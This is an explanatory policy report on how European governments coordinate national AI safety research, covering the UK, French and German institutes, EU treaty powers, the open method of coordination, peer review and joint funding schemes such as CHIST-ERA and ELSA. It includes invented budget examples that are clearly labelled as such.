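# Coordinating national AI safety research programmes in Europe by non-binding means

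## The institutes, funders and powers involved

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and of technical ways to prevent it. European governments that fund this research mostly do so separately. Each has its own funding agencies, and since 2023 the United Kingdom, France and Germany have also set up AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The European Union runs its own research programmes and supervises the developers of large AI models, but none of its institutions decides what national governments must fund or which findings they must share. Efforts to coordinate the national programmes therefore rely mostly on soft governance, meaning agreed aims, comparison, advice and voluntary commitments, with no legal penalty for governments that fail to follow them.

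The EU has used non-binding tools in general research policy for about twenty-five years. The AI institutes are far younger (the German one opened in August 2026), so most of the evidence on how well these tools work comes from general research policy.

### What AI safety research covers

Most AI safety research falls into four areas. Researchers who evaluate dangerous capabilities set a model tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or troubleshooting a step in producing a pathogen, and measure how far it gets. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, and to detect when it does not. Robustness researchers study whether a system still behaves properly when it meets unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks, such as prompts written to get round its refusals. Interpretability researchers trace the internal computations that produce a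 model's answers, so that they need not judge the model by its behaviour alone.

These lines of work need different things from a government. A university group can do much interpretability research on models with published weights. Testing whether an unreleased model could help a weapons programme requires the developer's consent and often staff with security clearance.

Governments also define "safety" differently. When the German institute opened, the news agency dpa-AFX reported that one of its two host authorities would handle "security", the protection of AI systems and their data against attack and misuse, and the other "safety". The agency illustrated "safety" with two ordinary product failures, a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour on an X-ray. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues,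 2026) reviews proposals in the German debate that go much further, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to loss of human control over AI, which is roughly the range of the British institute. Two governments could thus both report spending on AI safety but mean quite different research, which would make it awkward to set a common target.

Research also differs from supervision, although the two use many of the same tests and sometimes the same staff. A research programme produces knowledge about models, and an institute that wants to test a model before release usually depends on the developer's goodwill. A regulator applies rules to companies and, unlike a research institute, can compel them to comply. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, the Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate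 the model and impose fines.

### The institutes and the funders

| Body | Start | Host | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests models before and after release; does and funds safety research |
| INESIA, France | January 2025 | The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Joins up existing state bodies that evaluate AI models and study their risks |
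| AISI Deutschland (DE-AISI) | Decision 8 June 2026; announcement 31 August 2026 | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | Assesses risks and opportunities of advanced models; advises the federal government |
| AI Office, EU | 2024 | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act; evaluates them for systemic risk |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | 2018 | Public body under the same department as the UK institute | Research grants in all fields |
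| Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), France | 2005 | Public agency under the research ministry | Project grants in all fields |
| Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany | 1951, by merger | Self-governing association with federal and state money | Research grants in all fields |

The British institute began as a task force in 2023 and could recruit quickly. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by the think tank CFG, described it as a "startup within government". France instead built its institute, INESIA, from existing bodies. For France, the CFG overview still listed only an AI evaluation centre under Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national testing laboratory. INESIA later brought Inria and LNE together with the state cybersecurity agency and a government unit for platform analysis, without creating a new legal entity.

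Germany has done something similar for now. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to set up an AI safety institute, with the interior and digital ministries in the lead, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. The institute starts as what the government calls a virtual institution, which draws on existing staff and skills at the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. Pralle and colleagues point out that its permanent legal form is still undecided. The exact scope of its mandate is also undecided, although the government has said that the institute will not regulate. Both host authorities are regulators, which has already caused some dispute about the institute's design.

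The AI Office fits least well among the safety institutes. CFG noted in 2024 that it was the only member of the emerging group with regulatory powers, and that the Commission had designed it to implement the AI Act before giving it the duties of a safety institute. CFG argued that the AI Office was not a safety institute, and that a new scientific body should take over those duties. CFG made this judgement in the office's first months, before it had appointed a head for its AI safety unit, but the office still has both roles.

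Such bodies seem to be rare elsewhere in Europe. Italy joined the cooperation between institutes in 2024 but had not yet announced a detailed plan for its own. When the German digital industry association Bitkom argued for a German institute in June 2026, Euro Security's *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (2026) listed only two comparable institutes from Europe, the British and the French. The list may be incomplete, because Bitkom was arguing for a policy and could easily have missed a small unit inside another ministry. Spain has had a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, since 2023, but its main work is supervision.

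The cooperation began at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent. They agreed to support the development of AI safety institutes and to nurture networks between them. The statement loosely describes the institutes' role as some combination of safety research, testing and guidance, and CFG observed that each signatory could interpret this more or less as it liked. Signatories could also choose when to act. Germany, for example, endorsed the statement in 2024 and decided to establish an institute more than two years later. The international network that grew out of the summit has been called NAAIMES since December 2025.

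Most public research money goes through research councils and ministries rather than the institutes. These bodies fund science in general, so AI safety competes with every other subject. However, the UK institute also gives grants to outside researchers, some jointly with UKRI. The national funders have a common association, Science Europe, founded in 2011, but each answers to its own government for its budget.

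General research figures show that little of this money crosses borders in a coordinated way. *ERA Fabric Map* (Marinelli, Degelsegger and colleagues, 2014), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the aligned share of national public research budgets in 2010 at 4.27 per cent, or 1.47 per cent without contributions to the European Space Agency. Those figures are old and cover all of science, but they give a sense of how far national decisions outweigh common ones.

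### What the treaties allow

Two treaties divide powers between the EU and its member states. In most shared policy areas, such as the internal market or the environment, a member state may legislate only to the extent that the EU has not. Research is an exception. Article 4(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU; Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) allows the EU to define and run research programmes, but this must not prevent member states from exercising their own competence. If the EU launches a large programme on interpretability, for example, France may still fund the same topic, a rival approach or neither.

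Article 181 of that treaty adds that the Union and the member states "shall coordinate" their research activities so that national and EU policies are mutually consistent. This obligation looks strong, but the article's second paragraph gives the Commission modest means to pursue it. In close cooperation with the member state, the Commission may take "any useful initiative", in particular guidelines, indicators, exchanges of best practice and periodic monitoring. Neither paragraph defines consistency or sets a penalty for failing to achieve it.

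The treaty's list of measures for coordinating research closely resembles the open method of coordination, which EU leaders had adopted in Lisbon in 2000. As Marinelli and colleagues describe the method, governments fix common guidelines with timetables, establish indicators and benchmarks, translate the guidelines into national measures and targets, and then monitor progress to learn from one another. Governments applied it to the European Research Area, the EU's project of making national research systems work as one.

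National security, by contrast, remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State" under Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*. Under Article 346(1)(a) TFEU, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, a member state need not supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A finding that a model can help an attacker break into a power grid easily qualifies. The EU's Court of Justice has held in other fields that a government cannot exempt itself from EU law merely by invoking national security, but the treaty leaves governments wide discretion over what they share. Pralle and colleagues treat this division of powers as a reason to have a national institute. They argue that the AI Act's notion of systemic risk concerns effects on the Union market and harms that spread at scale, which leaves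 each country's own exposure for another body to address.

Since 2009, Article 182(5) TFEU has allowed the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers to establish "the measures necessary" for the European Research Area by the ordinary legislative procedure, which most EU laws follow. The treaties therefore do not rule out binding coordination of research. Marinelli and colleagues go too far when they reason that the spread of responsibilities means European research policy is "bound to be based on" collaboration and voluntary engagement.

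EU governments have declined to use legislation to coordinate their research. Reillon (2016) traces the debate in *The European Research Area*, a history of the project for the European Parliament's research service. In 2008 the Council agreed that coordination would proceed "on a voluntary basis", with different groups of countries taking part in different activities. In 2011 the committee of national officials that advises on the research area reported that member states did not widely support legislation and would accept it only where they agreed on a clear need. A year later the Commission considered four options: no change, a reinforced partnership, legal measures for particular sectors, and a framework directive, which would have bound governments to common objectives. It chose the partnership and kept legislation as an option if progress was too slow. In 2016 Reillon still found strong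 opposition to legislation in the Council. The Commission returned to the idea in 2025, when it announced plans for a European Research Area Act.

Non-binding coordination is the default for two separate reasons. Governments could bind themselves by EU law on research funding but have so far preferred not to. The treaties also allow a government to refuse to share security findings, and an ordinary EU research law could not override that. An AI safety institute deals with both research funding and security findings, often in the same project.

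### The United Kingdom's position

The UK, which has the oldest of these institutes, left the EU in January 2020, so neither the duty to coordinate research nor any future law under Article 182(5) applies to it. Since January 2024 it has been associated to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Association is a binding agreement about participation and money. British universities and companies can apply for most of the programme's grants and lead projects on much the same terms as their EU counterparts, and the British government pays into the budget. The agreement does not give the UK a vote on EU legislation or oblige it to align its national programmes with anyone else's.

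Associated countries take part in some of the non-binding forums. In 2014, Marinelli and colleagues recorded them as observers on the main advisory committee for the European Research Area. For AI safety, though, the Seoul network and direct agreements between institutes are more natural routes for cooperation, where EU membership makes little difference. British and German officials were in contact about the new German institute by early August 2026, before its formal announcement.

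### Soft governance and the four views of it

Soft governance differs from binding law in what happens when a government does not comply. If a member state breaks an EU regulation, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose financial penalties. If it misses a target agreed with its neighbours, it may have to explain itself at a meeting or be ranked low in a published table. Instruments often mix the two. Article 181 is binding treaty law that works through soft tools, and a joint competition for research grants leads to enforceable contracts although funders join voluntarily. In both cases the coordination counts as soft here because a government can decline to align its programme without a legal penalty.

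Disagreement about how to coordinate national research is older than AI safety. Reillon traces it to 1972, when the Commission first distinguished the coordination of national research policies from cooperation on common projects. Cooperation grew into the EU's research programmes, while coordination has progressed more slowly. There are now four views on how to coordinate AI safety research. One is that governments will bring their programmes closer together if they agree on targets, report on the same indicators and let officials and experts from other countries review their national systems. A second is that funders should run competitions together, because this requires them to agree on common priorities, whereas reporting to one another does not. A third, more limited proposal is for the institutes to agree on how to test models and compare results, while each country keeps control of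 its own budget. Those who find all of this too weak want a common European capacity to evaluate models, with binding duties to contribute to it and to share what it needs.

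## The view that shared targets and peer review can align national programmes

Supporters of shared targets argue that a government may accept a common objective even if it would refuse an EU law on how to spend its national research budget, because it can choose the means and change course later without a penalty. They therefore expect governments to agree sooner, and to more ambitious aims, than if a court could enforce them. They then expect comparison between countries to lead ministries to adjust their programmes. A ministry may see that a neighbour has found a better way to fund the same research, or it may dislike being near the bottom of a published table.

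The politicians who adopted the open method of coordination in 2000 had high hopes for it. António Guterres, the Portuguese prime minister who chaired the Lisbon summit, called it "a true revolution in our working methods", Agence Europe reported. He also expected it to keep the work of the EU's councils of ministers from lapsing between summits. The preparations for Lisbon relied on persuasion too. According to *The European Agenda for Economic and Social* (2018), Guterres visited every EU capital, and all the governments contributed ideas before the meeting.

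An obvious objection is that governments can easily forget a promise that was easy to make. Supporters answer that the promise only starts a procedure, so the strength of their view depends on the steps that follow.

### The open method of coordination, step by step

The EU's heads of state and government set out the four-part method in the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000).

Governments begin by agreeing on guidelines for the whole Union, with timetables for reaching the goals in the short, medium and long term. The clearest example from Lisbon is the goal of raising the employment rate from an average of 61 per cent to as close as possible to 70 per cent by 2010.

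They then choose indicators and benchmarks, which may be numbers or qualitative descriptions. The benchmarks are based on the best in the world, but leaders also wanted them tailored to different countries and sectors. For research, they asked for a set of indicators within three months and a European innovation scoreboard by June 2001.

Each country then turns the guidelines into its own targets and measures, a step in which governments keep most of their control. On employment, leaders recognised that countries started from different positions and asked them only to "consider" setting national targets. A government could choose a target below 70 per cent, or a different way to reach 70 per cent, and still follow the method.

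Finally, governments monitor and evaluate progress and review one another's policies, which the European Council described as "mutual learning processes". Leaders also decided that the Commission would write a yearly report based on agreed indicators, and that the European Council would meet every spring to discuss it. Governments that had done little would therefore know in advance when the subject would next be discussed.

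At Lisbon, leaders applied the method to research mainly as a way to benchmark national policies. In the same paragraph, they also asked for a mechanism for linking national research programmes voluntarily around "freely chosen objectives", which would require governments to act together rather than just compare their separate policies. They set no common figure for research spending until two years later in Barcelona, when they adopted a goal of 3 per cent of GDP.

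### How comparison is supposed to change policy

Supporters usually rely on three mechanisms, which need rather different conditions.

One way shared targets and peer review could align national programmes is through learning, in which governments study each other's methods and copy those they judge to work. This works only if the methods differ, because a government learns little from a neighbour that does the same thing. It also depends on officials being frank about failures and on policies still working in another country. A German official, for example, could copy the British institute's quick recruitment only if German public-service rules allowed something similar.

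Reputational pressure works by embarrassing governments. Kaiser and Prange (2002), in *A new concept of deepening European integration*, argued that common targets and mutual surveillance have a "disciplinary effect" even without sanctions. This happens only if the figures are comparable, the government is responsible for them, and someone whose opinion matters to the minister notices the result. A poor score on interpretability grants probably would not reach the front pages, as a poor score on employment can.

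The method can also help people inside a country who already want the change. A research agency that has asked for more money for years can point to a target its own government has signed, and an opposition member of parliament can quote a critical review by foreign experts. For this to work, there must be an organised group at home, the recommendation must be specific enough to use, and the review must be well timed, since one that appears a month after the budget is of little help. AI safety may have an advantage because the new institutes give the subject a permanent advocate within government.

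Peer review is meant both to help countries learn from each other and to put pressure on them, and these aims can conflict. An official who expects countries to be ranked has good reason to describe a failed programme favourably, and other countries then miss the most useful lesson. Keeping reports confidential would encourage frankness, but it would remove most of the pressure and deprive domestic reformers of material they could use. Whoever designs the process has to decide whether learning or pressure matters more.

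### Kaiser and Prange on the conditions in research

Kaiser and Prange used research policy to test whether the method could deepen European integration, and concluded that it could under certain conditions. They wrote two years after Lisbon and acknowledged that there was not yet enough evidence to evaluate the method's effects, so their argument is about its design.

On this view, shared targets and peer review suit policy areas where several levels of government hold significant powers and money, and where national systems differ in structure and performance. European research met these conditions. National and regional programmes accounted for more than 80 per cent of public-sector research. Germany did much of its public research in institutes outside the universities, while Sweden and Austria concentrated theirs within them. Sweden, Finland and Germany invested the most in research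 and development, and Spain, Portugal and Greece the least. Such differences make a uniform law awkward, but they also let governments compare their systems.

Kaiser and Prange then set several conditions. The EU would have to renounce harmonisation in research, meaning any attempt to make national systems the same. Otherwise regional governments with their own powers would see the method as another route to centralisation and resist it. They took this fear seriously because the Commission might use the method as a "foot in the door" for later legislation.

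Regions would also need a say in the guidelines and indicators, not just responsibility for implementing them. In Belgium, the communities and regions provided by far the largest share of public research money, and the German states ran their own innovation programmes. Indicators imposed from above can also damage learning, because regions that all work towards the same score stop trying different policies.

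The guidelines should need unanimous agreement in the Council, so that everyone who has to act on them feels committed. Their scope should stay limited and implementation voluntary, because negotiation gets harder with every additional level of government. But governments would have to do more than benchmark and write guidelines, because the OECD, which compares the policies of its mostly wealthy member countries, had already done that for years.

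Each of these conditions is sensible, but they are hard to combine. Unanimity gives the most reluctant government the most influence over the wording, which tends to produce vague objectives, and vague objectives weaken the pressure that Kaiser and Prange count on. They also expected majority decisions to be easier because the method is non-binding, which leaves governments with less to defend, but they still preferred unanimity for research for the sake of legitimacy.

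AI safety research has the features they looked for. The national institutes differ in structure, and Germany's federal and state governments both finance the country's main research funder. The field is also small enough to keep the scope limited. However, an objective agreed unanimously in the Council would leave out the United Kingdom. To include it, governments would have to use another forum or invite it to take part voluntarily.

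### Peer review of national research systems

Peer review is the most developed part of the method in research policy. Since 2015 the Commission has run a service for it, the Policy Support Facility, funded from the EU's research programme. According to the European Commission's *A New ERA for Research and Innovation* (2020), EU members and countries associated to the programme can use it. Because the UK is now associated again, the facility is one place where British, French and German officials could compare their systems on similar terms.

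It offers three services. In a peer review, a panel examines a country's research and innovation system as a whole. Specific support deals with a narrower problem that the government has named. In mutual learning exercises, officials from several countries that share a question visit one another and discuss what has worked.

A review starts when a government asks for one. The request sometimes follows the European Semester, the EU's yearly examination of national economic policies, in which the Commission may have criticised a problem such as a fragmented public research system. A panel of independent experts and policy-makers from other countries interviews ministries, funders and researchers, then writes recommendations, which the Commission publishes. The government may adopt all, some or none of them.

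Because governments volunteer for a review, they are likely to be more open to advice than if Brussels had sent inspectors. But the government most in need of a review may never request one, and a government that does can help define the question so that it avoids a sensitive subject. The European Commission called the design stage critical to a project's success.

By 2020 every member state had taken part in at least one activity, and the heaviest users included both high and low spenders on research. The Commission reported that national policy-makers found the advice extremely valuable, but this was feedback from clients to the organiser, so it shows satisfaction more than effect. In the same document, the Commission listed national ownership and implementation of the recommendations among the facility's main challenges.

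Governments have mostly planned to learn from one another about using and regulating AI. In 2018 the Commission and member states intended to exchange experience on AI in public services, including employment offices that match people to jobs. They also encouraged peer learning on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. A peer-learning exercise on AI safety research would need no new legal power. Several governments could ask for one on how to set up a national testing institute, for example, or how to fund researchers who need access to advanced models.

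### The Coordinated Plan on AI

The EU has already applied nearly all of the method to AI. In April 2018 all member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) followed in December, after six months of discussion with a group of national officials. The plan's main elements match the steps set out in Lisbon quite closely.

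| Step in the open method | Coordinated Plan of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Common objective | At least €20 billion of public and private investment in AI over 2018–2020, then a gradual rise to €20 billion a year during the next decade |
| National plans | A national AI strategy by mid-2019, with investment levels and measures; each government decides its form and content |
| Indicators | Investment measures and benchmarks for the uptake of AI, for agreement in 2019 |
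| Monitoring | A yearly check on progress, with data from the Commission's AI Watch service and regular meetings of national officials |
| Peer review | Peer learning and exchange of good practice, but no formal review of one country's strategy by others |

The investment target is less demanding of governments than it looks. It counts private money, which ministries can encourage but not order. The Commission proposed to contribute at least €1 billion a year from EU programmes, or 5 per cent of the eventual yearly total, so nearly all the rest had to come from national budgets and companies. There were no national quotas, so if the EU fell short, it would be difficult to say which government had failed.

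The request for national strategies was much easier to check. Five countries had a dedicated AI strategy at the end of 2018: France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the UK, then still a member. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) reported that most member states had adopted one, and it credited the plan. It added that the work had started a wider public debate in many countries, which is the kind of opening domestic reformers need. The OECD has since examined whether the strategies changed what governments did.

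The 2021 revision kept the goal of €20 billion a year and shifted the emphasis from writing strategies to carrying them out. The Commission encouraged governments to update their strategies, report on progress and draw on the EU's pandemic recovery fund. It also promised to propose a timetable and a method for the next review in 2022.

Very little of this concerned AI safety research, for which the 2018 plan has no target or budget line. The nearest items are principles, such as "security by design", and a call for substantial funding, with no amount given, against criminal and terrorist uses of AI. The European Commission did propose about €1.5 billion for test sites after 2020, but these were places such as hospitals, experimental farms and road corridors where companies could try out nearly finished products. Testing whether a general-purpose model can help someone build a weapon requires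 quite different facilities.

Safety research does not appear in any of the 17 chapter headings of the 2021 review. The closest is a chapter on a policy framework for trust in AI, although the review also mentions expert guidelines that list technical robustness and safety among seven requirements for trustworthy systems. The European Commission noted that the largest language models had grown more than 1,500-fold in two years, measured in parameters, the values a model learns in training. It cited this as an example of technology ready for wide adoption. Neither version of the plan covers military AI.

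The indicators had the same emphasis. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, began in 2020 by counting firms' use of chatbots, service robots and two kinds of data analysis. Those figures are useful for a policy of spreading AI through the economy. But a country could rank first on every indicator without funding any research into whether advanced models are safe, and its AI spending would still count towards the €20 billion target.

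Supporters can reply that objectives in a non-binding process are fairly easy to change. The European Research Area is a precedent. *Broadening Aims and Building Support in Science, Technology and Innovation Policy* (Ulnicane, 2015) traced its aims over 14 years and found that economic competitiveness dominated at first, while social and scientific goals came in later. Governments could add safety research to a revised AI plan in the same way, without amending a treaty or passing a law, though they would still have to agree on what to count.

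### A hypothetical cycle for AI safety research

This example and its figures are invented. Suppose five European governments agree in 2027 on one objective: by 2030 they will double their public funding for AI safety research and make the results usable in each other's countries. They choose two indicators. One is yearly public spending on AI safety research. The other is the share of publicly funded test methods that a team in another participating country has reproduced, meaning that it ran the same test and got a similar result.

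One of the five governments starts out spending €10 million a year. Its national plan includes a target of €20 million by 2030, a new grant programme on interpretability and a small fund for reproducing foreign tests. Another government might put the same money into its institute instead, and both would be following the common objective.

In 2030 the country reports that it spends €20 million and has met its target. A panel of experts and officials from the other four then reviews the projects and finds that €4 million of the €10 million increase is new grants. The other €6 million was already funding work on medical imaging software and self-driving cars before the plan began, but the ministry classed it under health and transport at the time. Spending has not doubled, whether "safety" is defined broadly or narrowly. If the term includes ordinary product failures, the €6 million belongs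 in the starting figure too, and spending has risen from €16 million to €20 million, or by 25 per cent. If it covers only severe risks from advanced models, and the original €10 million was all of that kind, spending has risen to €14 million, or by 40 per cent.

The other indicator also looks good, since foreign teams have reproduced six of the country's ten test methods. However, the panel notices that all six are sets of questions that a laboratory can put to a freely available model in an afternoon. Nobody has repeated the most informative test, in which a model spends days trying to break into a simulated company network, because it needs a lot of computing power and scarce specialists. A funder could raise the score just by paying for more question sets.

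The panel recommends a common definition of safety research, also applied to the starting year, and a separate count for expensive tests. In a published reply, the government accepts the definition but says it cannot afford the tests. The next cycle begins with better figures.

Dates, documents and reproduced tests are easy to count, and so is money once governments share a definition. Reviewers can also catch problems that indicators miss, which is the best argument for combining indicators with peer review. It is much harder to tell whether the research made anyone safer. If no serious accident happens by 2030, the reason may be better tests, more careful developers or luck. A method may also work well on today's models and fail on the next generation, and no yearly indicator would show that in advance.

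The two indicators would also not show whether the governments' programmes fit together. All five governments could double their spending and put most of it into the same popular topic. The panel could usefully draw up a table of projects by subject and point out the gaps. But to fill a gap, one country would have to move grants from researchers who expect them to a subject its neighbours need covered, and the others would owe it nothing in return.

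## The view that joint funding aligns programmes better than targets do

If reviewers find a gap in several countries' research, they can recommend that someone fill it, but no government has to pay. Supporters of joint funding want the countries' research funders to run a joint competition for the missing work. They argue that funders align their programmes when they have to agree on the text of a call, a review panel and a ranked list of projects, because each has then committed money.

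EU leaders asked for something like joint funding at Lisbon in 2000, alongside the open method of coordination. The first partnerships between public funders followed in 2002, according to the European Commission's *Performance of European Partnerships* (2022). The EU still pays for such links. Under one of its 2024 research calls, national policy-makers were to align their funding programmes on agreed priorities and run joint calls, according to *Factsheet No. 3*, an information sheet for applicants.

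### What funders have to agree on

To run a joint call, funders must settle questions that they can leave open when they only share a target, starting with the topic. The call text has to tell applicants which projects are eligible, so the funders cannot each use their own definition of AI safety. If a British funder wants research on models that deceive their users and a German one wants more dependable driving software, they can choose one subject, include both or abandon the call. In each case, they discover the disagreement before anyone spends money.

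Each funder then states how much it will contribute and which costs it will cover. The funders appoint reviewers, who judge all the proposals by the same criteria. The criteria in the 2025 call from CHIST-ERA, a consortium of funders for computing and communications research, were relevance to the topic, scientific and technological quality, impact, and the implementation plan.

The reviewers' ranking puts more pressure on a funder than a published table of indicators does. A minister who misses a spending target lets down no particular person or organisation, but if a funder refuses to pay for its own country's team in a highly ranked project, the foreign partners usually lose their grants too, and those partners' funders know why.

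Joint calls also make it harder to relabel old spending, because every grant is new and goes to a named project. But a funder can still use money that the same researchers would have received from an ordinary national competition. Funders that already agree on a subject are the most likely to launch a joint call on it, so a call may reflect existing alignment. A count of joint calls cannot distinguish these cases from calls that brought programmes into alignment, which weakens much of the evidence for this view.

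### Four forms of joint funding

ERA-NETs are consortia of national and regional funders that run calls together. CHIST-ERA began as one. Each project in its 2025 call needed three to six partners from at least three of the 13 participating countries and territories. Every partner applied to its own funder and had to meet that funder's conditions. The funders sign a CHIST-ERA memorandum of understanding on common procedures. Such memoranda are normally statements of intent, so a funder usually becomes legally bound to pay only when it signs a grant with the team it is funding. Grants to German teams in such networks average about €300,000, according to *ERA-Nets and JPIs*, TU Dresden's guide for its researchers.

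Co-funded European Partnerships have largely replaced ERA-NETs in the current EU programme. The AIR Centre's *SBEP Synergies Dashboard*, a guide for a marine research partnership, defines them as partnerships in which the EU adds money to a research programme that national bodies carry out. Funders take on more legal duties in these partnerships. ERA-LEARN, an EU-funded support service for research partnerships, explains in *Mixed funding mode* that the funders sign a grant agreement with the EU and must also sign a consortium agreement among themselves, which sets out how they share the EU's contribution.

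Research councils can also cooperate without a consortium. Under a lead-agency agreement, teams from two countries, such as France and Germany, submit one joint proposal to one of their national agencies. That agency organises the review, the other normally accepts the result, and each pays the team from its own country.

In a network of excellence, by contrast, the EU pays research organisations directly. The Commission writes the call and selects the network, and national funders have no part in either. The researchers can pass a limited share of the grant on to outside groups. In the call that produced ELSA, a network on safe and secure AI, the limit was 20 per cent of the EU's contribution in total and €60,000 for any one recipient, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

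| Form | Who decides | Who pays | What binds a national funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA-NET-type consortium | Funders choose the topic; a joint panel ranks the projects | Usually each funder, for its own country's teams | A memorandum with the other funders, then its own grant contracts |
| Co-funded European Partnership | Funders choose topics within a programme agreed with the Commission; a joint panel ranks the projects | National funders and the EU | Grant agreement, consortium agreement and its own grant contracts |
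| Lead-agency agreement | One agency runs the review; its partners normally accept the result | Each agency, for its own country's teams | Agreement between the agencies, then its own grant contracts |
| EU network of excellence | The Commission chooses the topic and the network | The EU | Nothing |

The argument for joint funding applies best to ERA-NETs and co-funded partnerships, where national funders must agree on a subject. Lead-agency agreements are usually open to proposals in any field, so they align procedures without changing national priorities. A network of excellence can help research groups work more closely together, but national ministries may carry on as before.

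### Virtual and real common pots

Funders must also decide whose money pays for whose researchers. In a virtual common pot, each funder pays only the teams from its own country. In a real common pot, the funders merge their money, and a central office pays for the best projects wherever the teams are. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds* notes that the same office monitors the projects, whereas in a virtual pot each national funder monitors its own teams. A funder that joins a real common pot must accept the joint body's decisions and, ERA-LEARN warns, may pay researchers who are neither residents nor nationals of its country.

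An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Funder A sets aside €4 million for a joint call on AI safety, funder B €2 million and funder C €0.5 million. Each national team costs €0.5 million. The reviewers rank five projects, all good enough to fund.

| Rank | Project | Teams from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | A, B, C | €1.5 million |
| 2 | P2 | A, C | €1 million |
| 3 | P3 | A, B | €1 million |
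| 4 | P4 | B, C | €1 million |
| 5 | P5 | A, B | €1 million |

With a virtual common pot, P1 uses up all of C's money. C cannot pay for its team in P2, so the funders reject that project, although A could easily afford its half. They fund P3, reject P4 because C still has no money, and fund P5, which ranks below both rejected projects. In total they spend €3.5 million of the €6.5 million available.

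A real common pot has enough money for all five projects, which together cost €5.5 million. C's three teams then receive €1.5 million, although C contributed only €0.5 million. A's teams receive €2 million, and even if A gets back the unspent €1 million, it has paid €1 million for researchers in C. A's finance ministry might well object, and C has little reason to contribute more next time.

If the EU instead adds €1 million and the funders reserve it for C's teams, all five projects go ahead and neither A nor B pays for a team in C.

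However, the funders could divide the EU's money differently. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls* describes a strictly proportional split, a reserve that fills gaps in the ranked list regardless of country, and a compromise between the two. With a proportional split, A would get about €615,000 of the EU's €1 million and C only €77,000, less than a sixth of what one team costs. The funders could then pay for only the same three projects as without the EU. If they divided half of the €1 million proportionally and kept the other half for gaps, C could afford a second team, which would save P2 but not P4.

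| Arrangement | Projects funded | Total spent | C's teams receive | From A's and B's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual common pot | P1, P3, P5 | €3.5 million | €0.5 million | Nothing |
| Real common pot | All five | €5.5 million | €1.5 million | €1 million |
| Virtual pot, EU €1 million split proportionally | P1, P3, P5 | €3.5 million | €0.5 million | Nothing |
| Virtual pot, half of the EU money for gaps | P1, P2, P3, P5 | €4.5 million | €1 million | Nothing |
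| Virtual pot, all of the EU money for gaps | All five | €5.5 million | €1.5 million | Nothing |

ERA-LEARN therefore recommends that funders not insist on equal shares of the EU's contribution. It says a range of 40 to 75 per cent has worked for the split, and advises funders to keep even that range flexible. It also advises them to seek more national money before using the reserve. In the example, C could save P2 by finding another €0.5 million at home.

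One attraction of a proportional split is that every funder knows in advance what it will get. A funder that has to justify its membership to a ministry may prefer this to a longer list of projects. But the split gives most of the EU's money to the country that needs it least.

### CHIST-ERA, TAILOR and ELSA

Most of the joint funding traceable to AI safety in Europe seems to come from the EU's own programme and the British institute. National funders acting together have contributed much less.

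National funders could support AI safety research jointly through CHIST-ERA, without a new organisation. CHIST-ERA covers computing as a whole, and its 2019 call included explainable machine learning, which overlaps with interpretability research. French and British funders took part in both the 2022 and 2025 calls. Germany was not listed for either year, and the number of countries and territories listed fell from at least 22 in 2022 to 13 in 2025. Funders can therefore join or leave between calls. A CHIST-ERA call on AI safety could bring in Britain and France quite quickly, but a German funder would first have to join.

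TAILOR was an EU-funded network of excellence on trustworthy AI. Linköping University's *TAILOR* describes it as an effort to reduce the fragmentation of European research. The network combined a research roadmap, a basic research programme, a fund for connecting researchers, and exchanges and joint supervision of doctoral students. Safety was only one of its topics, which CLAIRE, a European association of AI researchers, listed alongside explainability, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability.

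By its eighteenth month, TAILOR had produced more than 100 scientific articles, but just over 14 involved two or more partners, according to its official report on CORDIS. On that count, most of the early work came from single institutions in the network. Joint papers take time, and doctoral exchanges may lead to cooperation later, so the figure is a weak basis for judging the whole project. It does suggest that shared funding alone will not make researchers work together.

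ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, was closer to AI safety. It ran from September 2022 to August 2026, coordinated by CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre. The EU's grant was €7.43 million, according to the University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project*. ELSA built on ELLIS, a network of European machine-learning researchers, whose *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) reported another €2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Split among 26 institutions over four years, the total is about €96,000 a year each, roughly enough for one researcher.

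Angelov (2026), who led one of ELSA's work packages, lists in *ELSA* the network's output for that money as more than 200 open-access publications, more than 300 applications for doctoral places on its topics, software and a platform for benchmarks. These figures measure activity, not whether the network changed national programmes in Germany, Italy or Britain.

The Commission extended ELSA by a year (Engel, 2025, *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*), but the extension has now ended. A national funder that wants to keep a former member group together has to find the money itself, and no other funder has agreed to do the same.

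### The Alignment Project

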